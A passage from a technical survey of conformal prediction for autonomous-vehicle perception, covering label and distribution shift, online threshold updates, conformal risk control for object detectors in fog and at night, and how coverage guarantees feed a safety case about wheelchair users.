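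In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, three classes make up 10%, 60% and 30% of the calibration data but 30%, 20% and 50% of the test data. Dividing each class's test share by its calibration share gives weights of 3, 1/3 and 5/3. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its marginal coverage target, and the weighted version reached it.

Developers can estimate class frequencies in the field without labelling field data. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of wheelchair users and 5% of cars as wheelchair users. If it gives that label to 16% of field images, the true share q must satisfy 0.6q + 0.05(1−q) = 0.16, so q is 20%. Label shift is easier to correct than covariate shift because it requires one number per class instead of a ratio for every possible image. The calculation is wrong if wheelchair users look different in the field and the classifier recognises a smaller share of them.

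The marginal guarantee is exact when the weights are known, but Podkopaev and Ramdas prove it for estimated weights only in the limit of infinite data and under a further technical condition. Separate thresholds for each class don't require estimates of class frequencies in the field, so they are the better choice for a dangerous class with enough examples. Weights are more useful when there are too many classes to calibrate separately and marginal coverage is enough.

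### A bound for gradual change

Developers sometimes expect a change but can't describe it well enough to calculate weights. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the resulting loss of coverage using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means they don't overlap.

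The developer gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, fixed without looking at the data. The new case has weight 1. If the cases are independent, coverage is at least:

1 − α − 2 × (sum of weight × distance over the calibration cases) / (1 + sum of weights)

The distance here is between the distributions of that calibration case and the new case. Comparing the distributions of their scores is enough, so coverage doesn't suffer if a new road surface changes every image but not the scores.

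The bound also works within one class. Suppose a developer has 50 scooter images from each of the last four quarters, and their score distributions are at distances of 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14 from the current one, starting with the newest. With a 90% target, three choices of weights give these results:

| Weights, newest quarter first | Coverage is at least | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|
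| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 74.1% | 200 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 80.2% | 132 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 86.1% | 50 |

Giving old data less weight improves worst-case coverage but leaves fewer effective examples, so realised coverage varies more. These figures are lower limits, so actual coverage may be higher, and it could exceed 90% if scooters became easier to recognise. When all calibration cases come from one distribution, comparing it directly with the field distribution gives a better limit, because coverage can then fall by at most the distance between the two.

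Barber and colleagues demonstrate the method on Australian electricity data, where ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90% coverage for a long stretch. Giving more weight to recent data kept coverage near the target. If the data are exchangeable, fixed weights don't reduce the guaranteed coverage. The bound's weakness is that nobody knows the distances. Estimating them for a rare class takes many labelled field examples, which a developer could use to recalibrate instead. In a safety argument, the bound is therefore mainly useful for stating how much change the system could tolerate.

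### Weights and groups together

Several papers from 2026 combine weights with guarantees for groups. The method in *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) handles calibration data from several sources, such as hospitals, when each source's share of future use is known. For example, a fleet operator might know that 60% of next year's driving will be in a city that supplied only 10% of the calibration data. The method extends the quantile regression of Gibbs and colleagues by weighting each source by its future share. It guarantees coverage in every named group, even when groups overlap.

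The guarantee is exact if a central server has all the scores. In the version that protects local data, each source sends only a compressed summary, and the coverage bound depends on how strongly the source compresses it. The method also assumes the data within each source don't change. Wen and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover unknown or newly emerging groups, so it wouldn't apply to the new type of scooter.

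Lee and colleagues also allow the inputs to change within groups. They want to predict cholesterol levels in the current US population from earlier survey years. Their weights account for changes in both each demographic group's share and the continuous features within the group, such as age or body measurements. In simulations, coverage was close to the target, while methods that corrected only for group shares sometimes gave far too much or too little. The guaranteed coverage falls below the target by an amount that depends on the error in the weights, and the theoretical rate depends on the number of continuous features, which is a serious obstacle for images.

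*Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also weights calibration cases, but does so to make realised coverage vary less, using known facts such as a group's true share. It assumes that calibration and field data have the same distribution, so it would not correct a shift. In the example with cars and wheelchair users, the paper's formula implies that knowing the true share of wheelchair users would reduce the variance of the pooled method's overall coverage by about a sixth.

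### Thresholds that adjust after every case

Online conformal prediction does not assume exchangeability. The system issues a prediction set, learns the true label and adjusts the threshold before the next case. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which raises the threshold by η(1−α) after a miss and lowers it by ηα after a covered case, where η is a step size that the user chooses. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a covered case lowers it by 0.005.

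Adding up these steps over T cases gives:

final threshold = starting threshold + η × (number of misses − αT)

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside this range. When it is above 1, it covers every case and so falls, and when it is below 0, it misses every case and so rises. If it starts inside the range, it can change by at most 1.05 in this example, so the number of misses differs from αT by at most 21. Over 10,000 cases, that puts the miss rate within about 0.2 percentage points of α. The argument uses no probability, so it holds even if an adversary picks the cases. But over 50 cases the miss rate could differ from α by up to 42 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee.

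Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, extend the rule to overlapping groups. As in BatchGCP, the threshold is a sum of group coefficients, and each case changes only the coefficients of the groups it belongs to. They prove that the coefficients grow no faster than the square root of the total number of cases. A group's coverage therefore approaches the target if its number of cases grows faster than that square root. They also show that an online algorithm can have an average pinball loss as low as the best fixed threshold's and still have poor coverage.

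The step size is hard to choose because a value that suits a stable period may react too slowly to a sudden change. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, avoid this choice with a method called POGO. For each group, the algorithm bets on the sequence of hits and misses, and the size of the bet becomes the group's coefficient. A run of misses makes betting on further misses profitable, so the coefficient grows quickly.

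POGO's bound depends mainly on the number of cases in the group, which helps rare groups. With 50,000 cases, 20 groups, scores between 0 and 1 and a 90% target, it limits the deviation to about 4.6 percentage points in a group of 2,500 cases. In a group of 50 cases, or one in a thousand, the limit is 66 points, so even this method guarantees very little for a group that rare.

Bharti and colleagues also measured the longest run of consecutive misses in any group, which average coverage doesn't reveal. In one simulation, the scores of a rare group jumped after a third of the 50,000 cases. Two methods with fixed step sizes that had worked well before the jump still reached adequate average coverage, but they had longer runs of misses than POGO. On hospital and stock market data, POGO gave slightly narrower intervals than its competitors, and its coverage fell 1 to 2 points short of the target.

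### When each miss can cause harm

An online method raises its threshold only after a miss, so it has to miss some cases before it adapts. Suppose the threshold for scooters is 0.50 and a new type of scooter always scores 0.85. With the step size above, the method misses the first eight in a row and about one in ten after that. Long-run coverage still approaches 90%, as guaranteed, but if a miss can lead to a collision, the first eight misses matter more than the long-run average. The online guarantee limits only the share of misses over the whole sequence, whereas calibration on exchangeable data limits the probability of a miss on the next case.

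Misses can also cluster in time. A method may cover a group for months, miss many cases in one foggy week, and still meet its guarantee of long-run average coverage. A larger step size shortens these runs of misses but makes the thresholds swing more, which produces unnecessarily large sets after a miss.

Another difficulty is that the algorithm needs true labels, which are most likely to be missing when the system has failed. If a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian and nothing happens, its log may record an empty road. The algorithm then receives no record of the miss and doesn't raise the pedestrian threshold.

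The group methods also require group membership to be known before the prediction. A developer can use "night" as a group but not "pedestrian", because the true label is available only afterwards. The developer can instead update a separate threshold online for each class, since coverage of pedestrians depends only on the pedestrian threshold. This still requires the label of every pedestrian, including the ones the system missed.

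These methods work better when labels arrive reliably and early misses do no damage. For example, a vehicle may misclassify an object 150 metres away and identify it correctly at 50 metres, while there is still time to brake. The later identification can serve as the label for the earlier prediction, provided that it is correct.

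## From class labels to detected objects

The methods so far start with one object and predict its class. A vehicle's camera system has to find the objects first. An object detector takes a whole image and proposes rectangular boxes, each with class probabilities and a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the box contains an object. The system drops boxes that largely overlap one with a higher score, then discards those that score below a chosen threshold.

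If no remaining box matches a pedestrian, there is no prediction set for that pedestrian, and class-conditional coverage does not count the miss. A guarantee for a detector can therefore concern three different quantities:

- **Class:** how often the label set of a detected object contains its true class.
- **Box:** how often the box of a detected object, enlarged by a margin, contains the whole object.
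- **Objects found:** what fraction of the real objects the detector misses.

Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians. If 90% of the label sets for these 80 contain "pedestrian", the label set is right for 72 people. If 90% of the boxes also contain the whole person, both the label set and the box are right for between 64 and 72 people. Both percentages are calculated only over the 80 detected pedestrians, so they leave out the 20 that the detector missed.

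Whether an object counts as detected depends on how developers match its true box to a predicted one. They usually require the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, to exceed some minimum. A lower minimum lets more objects count as detected, but it also admits worse boxes, which need wider margins.

### Conformal risk control

Limiting the fraction of missed objects requires a guarantee for losses between 0 and 1. If an image shows five pedestrians and the detector finds four, the loss for that image is 0.2. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, extends split conformal prediction to such losses.

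The method tunes one setting, λ, where a larger λ means larger prediction sets. For a detector, λ can be one minus the confidence threshold, so a larger λ keeps more boxes. Each loss must lie between 0 and a known maximum B, and it must never rise as λ grows. With n calibration cases, the method picks:

λ = smallest value for which (sum of calibration losses at λ + B) / (n+1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. If the loss is 1 when the prediction set omits the true label and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. The proof of the bound is also similar to the one for split conformal prediction.

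- Consider the smallest λ at which the average loss of all n+1 cases, including the new one, is at most α. This value does not depend on the order of the cases.
- By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss at this value is the same as any other case's, so it is at most α.
- The rule doesn't know the new case's loss and puts in the maximum, B. It therefore picks the same λ or a larger one.
- A larger λ never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

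The argument also requires the loss of every case to be α or less at the largest available λ, which is a real restriction for detectors.

The last step of the proof fails if a loss can rise with λ. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes the standard repair, which replaces each loss at λ by the highest loss at λ or any larger value. This restores the guarantee, but the sets may become much larger if the original loss often rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two parts. Monotone losses make the algorithm stable, meaning roughly that leaving out one case does not raise the loss, and stability implies risk control. An algorithm that is stable for another reason can therefore also have a guarantee.

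### A confidence threshold for each group

To get a guarantee for each group, we apply the same rule to each group's own calibration cases, as in Mondrian conformal prediction:

λ of a group = smallest value for which (sum of the group's losses at λ + B) / (number of its cases + 1) ≤ α

Aldirawi and Guo prove that the expected loss in each group is then at most α. They warn that B must be a true upper limit on the loss, and that the highest loss in the calibration set is not a safe substitute. Both B and α may differ between groups.

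Suppose a developer has 199 calibration images from clear weather and 49 from fog, and allows the detector to miss 20% of objects on average. The table shows invented values for the sum of the images' losses at four confidence thresholds, with the average miss fraction in brackets.

| Confidence threshold | Clear, 199 images | Fog, 49 images | All 248 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 55.0 (27.6%) | 24.0 (49.0%) | 79.0 |
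| 0.5 | 37.0 (18.6%) | 17.0 (34.7%) | 54.0 |
| 0.3 | 28.0 (14.1%) | 12.5 (25.5%) | 40.5 |
| 0.1 | 20.0 (10.1%) | 8.6 (17.6%) | 28.6 |

With B = 1, the losses for all images together may sum to at most 0.2 × 249 − 1 = 48.8, which gives a pooled threshold of 0.3. At this threshold, the detector meets the overall limit but misses a quarter of the objects in fog. If the groups are calibrated separately, the losses may sum to at most 39 in clear weather and 9 in fog. The thresholds are then 0.5 for clear weather and 0.1 for fog, and both groups stay within 20%.

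This loss gives every image equal weight, however many objects it shows. Suppose a detector finds the only object in each of nine images but misses all 11 objects in a tenth. The average loss per image is 10%, but the detector has missed 55% of the objects. The loss also treats all classes alike, so a detector could meet the budget by finding cars and missing pedestrians. To limit missed pedestrians, a developer can calibrate a separate threshold for boxes labelled "pedestrian", using only the calibration images that contain pedestrians and defining the loss as the fraction of pedestrians missed.

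### Margins around railway signals

Early work on conformal object detection focused on the bounding box. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues studied light signals in video from French trains. They measured how far each detected signal extended beyond each side of its predicted box, and used these distances as conformal scores. A box has four sides, so they divided α by four and calibrated a margin for each side.

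Before calibration, only 10.6% of the detected signals lay entirely inside their boxes. Adding margins of a fixed number of pixels, calibrated to a 90% target, raised this to 92.1%. The researchers point out that box margins cannot help with signals the detector misses, and that the result depends on the quality of the detector.

A second study by the same team, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), shows how much this matters. It used 3,414 images to compare margins for detected signals with margins that limit to 10% the average fraction of all signals left uncovered. The table gives the "stretch" (roughly the factor by which a box's sides grow) for margins in pixels.

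| Detector | Detected signals only | All signals |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 1.35 | impossible |
| DETR | 1.81 | impossible |
| DiffusionDet | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on signals | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, retrained on signals | 1.61 | 3.36 |

YOLOv5m seems best when only detected signals count, but this is because it outputs few boxes, mostly for easy signals, and so needs only small margins. When every signal counts, the version without retraining cannot meet the target. If an image contains a signal but the detector returns no box, there is no box to enlarge, so the loss is 1 for any margin. At the fixed confidence threshold of 0.3, YOLOv5m and DETR returned no box for too many images that contained signals.

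The stretch also depends strongly on the loss. For DiffusionDet, an older criterion required at least 75% of the signals in an image to lie entirely inside the boxes, which led to a stretch of 9.83. Limiting the average uncovered area of the signals to 10% needed a stretch of only 1.56. A later stage that reads a signal's colour may work with most of the signal's area, so the weaker guarantee could be more useful.

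The study may still understate the number of missed signals. Andéol and colleagues selected video frames by running a detector with a low confidence threshold, then marked all visible signals by hand. Frames in which that detector found nothing were left out of the data. They also state that they do not consider false positives, which are boxes without a real object.

### Class sets first, then boxes

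The margin a box needs depends on the object's class, since errors for a bus are larger in pixels than errors for a bicycle. But the detector may get the class wrong, and then the system would use the wrong margin. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) solves this with class-conditional calibration in two steps.

1. Calibrate a separate label threshold for each class at 99% coverage, and compute a label set for each detected object.
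2. Calibrate separate box margins for each class at 90% coverage. For a new object, use the largest margin among the classes in its label set.

If the label set contains the true class, the margin is at least as large as that class requires. The label step fails for at most 1% of detected objects in each class and the box step for at most 10%, so both succeed for at least 89%. Timans and colleagues state 89.1%, the product of 0.99 and 0.9, which requires the two errors to be independent.

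They tested the method on three image collections, reporting mainly on people, bicycles, motorcycles, cars, buses and trucks. The label sets averaged at most four labels, and both labels and boxes consistently reached their coverage targets. Using only the most likely class gave smaller boxes but too little label coverage, while using the margins of all classes was safe but made the boxes unnecessarily large.

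Conformal calibration brought coverage much closer to the target than a deep ensemble, which combines several separately trained networks. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the ensemble's box intervals covered only 21% of objects with a 90% target. The simplest conformal version covered 88% with the same type of detector, but the conformal intervals were about 4.5 times as wide. Margins of fixed width covered too few large objects, even though coverage within each class was on target. Scaling the margins by the disagreement within an ensemble made coverage more even across sizes, but did not guarantee coverage for each size.

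All these figures apply only to detected objects, as Timans and colleagues state. Their method cannot recover a person the detector missed.

### Calibrating the confidence threshold first

The confidence threshold determines which boxes remain, so a guarantee that covers missed objects requires calibrating this threshold too. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) proposes SeqCRC, which first uses conformal risk control to set the confidence threshold and then calibrates box margins and label sets for the remaining boxes.

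The second stage depends on a threshold computed from the same calibration images, which would normally break the exchangeability argument. SeqCRC therefore computes two confidence thresholds. It computes the one for new images using the worst possible loss for the unknown case, which keeps more boxes. It computes the other using a loss of zero, which keeps fewer boxes, and uses it only to calibrate the second stage. The margins and label sets are thus calibrated under slightly harder conditions than those in use.

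The method matches every real object to its nearest predicted box, so an object without its own box still counts. That object's loss is high unless another box covers it after enlargement. The guarantee requires at least one predicted box in every image that contains an object, and losses that never rise as the threshold falls. The second condition can fail slightly because lowering the threshold may add a box that replaces an object's better match, so Andéol and colleagues use the standard correction for non-monotone losses.

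One version of the first-stage loss compares the number of boxes with the number of real objects and counts any shortfall as missed objects. It ignores location, so four boxes on a billboard can make up for four undetected pedestrians. A 2% limit on this loss therefore does not mean that the detector finds 98% of objects.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, reproduced four of the published configurations on COCO, with 2,500 calibration images and a total error budget of 10%. Undetected objects made the prediction sets larger. When the method matched objects to boxes by position, the label sets contained about 41 of the 80 classes. When it matched them by class, the label sets averaged only 0.7 labels, but the boxes had to be enlarged by a factor of about 20. The nearest box to a missed object usually has the wrong class, and a box with the right class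 may be on the other side of the image. The two configurations also differed in other settings, so matching may not explain the whole difference.

Taylor and colleagues found nearly the same numbers of boxes and labels as the original paper, but much smaller margins in the configuration that matches by position, where the stretch was 1.30 instead of 3.87. They suspect that the public code misplaces boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. A test on one configuration with 300 calibration images supported this, so the published margins for this detector are probably too large.

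### Keeping the whole runway in the picture

Box margins on their own are useful when missed objects are rare and the next stage needs the whole object. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues apply them to a landing system that crops the runway from a camera image, finds its corners and calculates the aircraft's position. If the crop cuts off a corner, the calculation may fail.

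Two YOLO detectors scored 96.9% and 98.1% on average precision, a standard measure that combines missed objects and false positives over all confidence thresholds. Under this measure, a box is correct if it overlaps the runway enough. When the researchers also required the box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%. Adding conformal margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels to the boxes raised these stricter scores to between 53% and 57%, while ordinary average precision stayed above 92%.

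Target coverage was only 70%, and measured coverage was between 73.9% and 77.1%. Even after calibration, about a quarter of the boxes cut off part of the runway, which is far too many for a landing system that relies on a single image. Every image contained exactly one annotated runway, and Zouzou and colleagues calculated the margins from matched boxes. Their evidence therefore concerns the size of the box, and the margins offer no protection if the detector misses the runway.

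### A confidence threshold for each kind of weather

Fog and darkness lower detectors' confidence scores, so a fixed threshold discards more boxes around real objects. Taylor and colleagues use conformal risk control to set a separate threshold for each weather condition. Their paper is a preprint, and some experiments are still planned, but the results for these thresholds are complete.

The detector was YOLOv8x, trained on COCO and not retrained for bad weather. The loss is the fraction of objects in an image for which no remaining box has the right position and class. Unlike the box count in SeqCRC, boxes on billboards do not affect this loss. The budget allowed the detector to miss 20% of the objects in an image on average.

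The first dataset, DAWN, contains real traffic images in fog, rain, sand and snow. After removing images with unreliable labels, the researchers had between 187 and 256 per condition. They randomly split these into calibration and test halves 200 times, keeping near-duplicate images in the same half. With one threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the budget there in 98% of the splits. Using a separate threshold for each condition kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in all four, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

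These miss rates are slightly below 20% because the formula adds a loss of 1 for the new image. With 100 calibration images, the average calibration loss may be at most 19.2%. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so a vehicle that uses one particular set may have a miss rate above 20%.

The second dataset, BDD100K, is much larger and consists of frames from car cameras. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, depending on the weather, because of the shift between calibration and field conditions. Separate thresholds for the night conditions corrected for it but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

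### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Calibration lowers the confidence threshold until the boxes above it include enough real objects. It doesn't improve the detector itself, so the boxes above the threshold also include false alarms. When the detector separates objects from background well, a small reduction is enough. At night, many real objects score as low as shadows and reflections. If only one in 100 boxes near the threshold is real, finding one more object adds 99 false alarms on average.

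Conformal risk control bounds the misses but not the number of false alarms. A vehicle can't brake for 117 false alarms in every frame, so a threshold that keeps misses within the limit may be unusable. Some of these may be duplicate boxes around real objects, which the study also counts as false alarms, and a later stage could filter out others by comparing successive frames. But such a filter would also discard some real objects, so the guarantee would apply to the final output only if the developer included the filter in the calibration.

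The same drawback appears in medicine. Taylor and colleagues cite Hulsman and colleagues (2025), who calibrated a detector of lung nodules in CT scans to a target miss rate of at most 10%. The detector produced 2.25 false alarms per scan for nodules that at least three readers had marked, but 118 when the data included nodules on which few readers agreed.

Some budgets cannot be met, however many false alarms are allowed. Even when Taylor and colleagues kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.001, YOLOv8x missed between 11% and 18% of the objects, so no threshold can meet a 10% budget. Budgets just above this miss rate need more data than usual. If 18% of the objects in the calibration images have no box at any threshold, a 20% budget requires at least 40 images, compared with four if the detector could find every object.

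Undetectable objects also violate an assumption of the proof, which requires the loss to fall to α or less at some threshold. If an image contains one pedestrian and the detector never proposes a box for that person, the loss is 1 at every threshold. A developer can fix this by adding a last resort, such as handing control to a human driver, and counting its loss as zero. The system then uses the last resort whenever calibration finds no threshold within the budget. Flagging budgets that no threshold can meet, as in the study, has a similar effect.

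Separate thresholds also require the vehicle to know the current weather. If it mistakes fog for clear weather, it applies a threshold that is too high and misses more objects than the limit allows. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not reliably identify fog. When the weather is uncertain, the vehicle could use the lowest confidence threshold among the possible conditions, just as overlapping groups can use the most cautious threshold. This preserves the limit on misses but causes extra false alarms in conditions where a higher threshold would have been enough.

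Taylor and colleagues propose instead to let users choose how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. They call this number λ and train a second model to estimate the probability p that a box contains a real object. The system should keep the box if p is at least 1/(1+λ). As with the planner who weighed a missed event against a needless reaction, the cut-off depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the system keeps every box with a probability of at least 9.1%.

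Separate thresholds for each kind of weather were no better than a single threshold on this measure of total cost. They equalise the miss rates but produce more false alarms, which may outweigh the benefit of finding more objects.

The new rule needs no weather label, but its probabilities have to be accurate in every kind of weather. They were accurate on BDD100K overall. In the fog images from DAWN, however, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability of about 9.1% were real, so the rule would discard some boxes that are worth keeping. Multicalibration is meant to correct this kind of error within a group. Taylor and colleagues plan to recalibrate the probabilities for each condition and to apply conformal risk control to λ to guarantee a limit on misses. That limit would again require the vehicle to identify the current condition.

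## What the guarantee can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Conformal prediction can supply evidence for one kind of claim in this argument, namely how often the system recognises a particular class or works in a particular group of situations. We can judge how useful this evidence is by building the argument for a single danger and seeing what else it needs.

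### An argument about wheelchair users

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems on behalf of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. They also search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. For a vehicle that shares the road with wheelchair users, this approach could lead to the following chain:

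1. The vehicle does not hit wheelchair users.
2. Within its stated operating conditions, it hits at most one wheelchair user in a given number of driving hours.
3. Perception failures cause at most a given share of these collisions.
4. In nearly every encounter, "wheelchair user" enters the prediction set early enough for the vehicle to stop.
5. The set contains the true class in at least 99% of encounters, with 95% confidence.

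The step between the third and fourth claims is easy to overlook. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that the Adelard templates discuss it only briefly. The templates include a sample claim about crashes per million miles and another that a detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of images, but they don't show how the second figure affects the first. Salay and colleagues connect the two levels by splitting the crash rate into factors, roughly as follows:

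crash rate from perception errors = sum over dangerous scenarios of (frequency of the scenario) × (share with a hazardous series of errors) × (share of those that end in a crash)

The fifth claim limits the middle factor, the rate at which perception fails in an encounter. Suppose a vehicle encounters a wheelchair user in its path once every 100 hours, perception fails in 1% of encounters, and a fifth of these failures end in a collision. That is one collision every 50,000 hours, so a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would hit a wheelchair user every five days on average.

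Salay and colleagues further divide the error rate by conditions that affect only perception. They multiply the frequency of each condition by the error rate in it and add the results. Group-conditional coverage suits this calculation because it gives a separate limit on the error rate for each named condition. If the fleet moves to a city with more fog, the developers can recalculate the total from the new weather frequencies.

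The fifth claim also needs a precise definition of a successful encounter. Suppose the planner needs the prediction set to include the true label in at least 10 of the last 60 frames before the vehicle can no longer stop in time. The encounter's score is the tenth-lowest score of the true label in those frames, where the score is infinite if a frame has no box for the person. The requirement is met exactly when the encounter's score is at or below the threshold.

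With the minimum of 299 independent encounters, the threshold is the highest score. If the detector misses one of these people in too many frames, that score is infinite and there is no usable threshold. With 473 encounters, the threshold can be the second-highest score, so it remains usable after one such failure.

### What each link assumes

| Assumption | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
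| The group matches the danger | A written definition with borderline cases, fixed before calibration | The class includes a small subgroup with poor coverage |
| The labels are correct | A second labelling of random footage, checked against another sensor | Labellers overlook people who are hard to see |
| Calibration and field encounters are exchangeable within the operating conditions | A sampling plan and records of place, time and weather | Most examples come from a few streets in summer |
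| The calibration set is fixed | Version records for the model, score, data and threshold | Developers calibrate several times and keep the most convenient result |
| The planner acts on every label in the set | Planner tests with several labels and with none | The planner follows only the most likely label |

Each of these defeaters can greatly weaken the claim. If people on mobility scooters make up 5% of the class, their coverage could be as low as 80% even when coverage for the whole class is 99%. If labellers overlook the 2% of wheelchair users who are hardest to recognise, those people never enter the calibration set, and true coverage may be only 97%.

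Repeated calibration is a less obvious problem. Suppose a team calibrates with ten different sets of 299 encounters and keeps the lowest threshold because it causes the fewest false alarms. The chance that this threshold's coverage is below 99% is about 40%, compared with 5% for a threshold from a single set. The team would do better to pool all 2,990 encounters and compute one threshold.

How the planner uses the prediction sets matters just as much. In the earlier example with 40 wheelchair users, separate thresholds produced sets containing the correct label for 37 of them, but 11 of those sets also contained "car". If the planner treats those 11 people as cars, it responds correctly to only 26 of the 40.

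Exchangeability also depends on how the vehicle drives. If human drivers recorded the calibration encounters and the automated vehicle approaches crossings faster than they did, it gets fewer frames in which to recognise someone. A change to the planner can therefore invalidate a threshold even when the perception model stays the same.

### From coverage to harm

A vehicle can still hit a person when its prediction set contains the true class, because it may misjudge which lane the person is in, predict the wrong movement or brake too late. If the class, the position and the predicted movement are each correct in 99% of encounters, the union bound guarantees only that all three are correct in at least 97%.

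Omitting the true label from a prediction set doesn't always cause harm. If the set contains "pedestrian" instead of "wheelchair user", the vehicle may still brake in the same way. Developers could therefore count an encounter as covered when the set contains any label that triggers the right response. The statistical claim then relates more directly to the danger, and the threshold can usually be lower. But treating the two labels as interchangeable would be a mistake if the planner predicts that pedestrians will step over a kerb that a wheelchair can't cross.

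*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) links the conformal guarantee to harm mathematically. It uses conformal prediction to bound a perception system's errors, then calculates every state the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within those bounds. If none of these states is unsafe, the whole run is safe with the stated probability. The paper tests the method on a simulated car and a one-tenth-scale racing car. The method requires a known model of the vehicle's dynamics and a fixed controller. On a public road, it would also need a model of how other people move.

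Their work also shows why developers can't multiply error rates for single frames, because a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The union bound doesn't assume independence, but it requires much stricter coverage in each frame. For a run of 173 frames with a total error limit of 1%, each frame needs 99.994% coverage, and a finite threshold at that level requires at least 17,299 calibration runs. Geng and colleagues note that such bounds soon become too conservative to be practical. With one score for the entire run, 99 calibration runs are enough for a finite threshold.

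Even a well-founded claim of 99% falls far short of what safety functions usually require. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours for the most critical functions. That target does not apply to classification errors, but it gives a sense of scale. To reach the same rate in the example above, perception could fail in at most one of every 200,000 encounters. Demonstrating this directly with 95% confidence would take about 599,000 independent encounters, or 60 million hours of driving.

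Developers rely on several layers of protection. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of wheelchair users, and their misses are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. But a person partly hidden behind a parked van may be hard for both sensors to detect. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how often the layers fail together, which separate coverage figures for each sensor can't provide.

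Finally, the safety case has to pair the coverage claim with a limit on false alarms, because a vehicle that included "wheelchair user" in every prediction set would meet the claim but could hardly move.

### Comparison with an ordinary test

An engineer could also choose a threshold by hand and test it on held-out encounters. Vovk's guarantee for a fixed calibration set closely resembles the one from such a test, and both use the same binomial formula. In a test, the engineer fixes the threshold and then counts the misses, k, whereas in conformal calibration the engineer fixes k and then places the threshold so that k scores lie above it. With 299 cases and 95% confidence, both methods support a claim of 99% coverage for k = 0, 98.4% for k = 1 and 97.4% for k = 3.

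If k is fixed first, conformal calibration always finds a threshold that supports the claim, provided there are enough examples. A hand-picked threshold with a true coverage of exactly 99% has only a 5% chance of passing a test that allows no misses in 299 encounters, and even one with a true coverage of 99.9% fails about a quarter of the time. With conformal calibration, a poor classifier leads to large sets and frequent false alarms instead of a failed test.

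Prediction sets also signal uncertainty while the system is running. When a set contains both "car" and "wheelchair user", the planner can slow down until later frames resolve the ambiguity. Such sets don't require the coverage guarantee, though, because any fixed threshold can produce them, even one chosen by hand.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, claim a much larger advantage. They use Mondrian conformal prediction, with dangerous situations as the class of interest, to tune warning systems to miss at most a chosen share of these situations. They say about 30 dangerous examples are enough for a 5% limit, while their formula for an ordinary statistical guarantee gives about 600 at 95% confidence. By that formula, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/limit².

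That comparison overstates the difference because it uses Hoeffding's inequality. The exact binomial formula requires only 59 examples without a miss. The 30 examples support only a claim about the average over calibration sets, and about one set in five produces a system that misses more than 5%. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in one particular system needs 59 examples with either method.

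A calibrated system still needs an independent test, which can reveal programming errors, wrong labels or a difference between the calibration data and the field. The pass mark should allow for some misses by chance. Suppose the threshold is the highest of 299 calibration scores and the test uses 299 new encounters. If both samples come from the same population, the highest of all 598 scores is equally likely to be in either one. A correctly calibrated system therefore has at least one miss in half of such tests. Six or more misses would occur only about 1.5% of the time and would be a good reason to investigate.

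### For and against conformal evidence

Luo and colleagues present their bound as a safety assurance and call a warning system safe if its miss rate is within the chosen limit. They acknowledge that a system that always warns meets this definition, so they also report false alarms. One of their experiments used 952 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration. The miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

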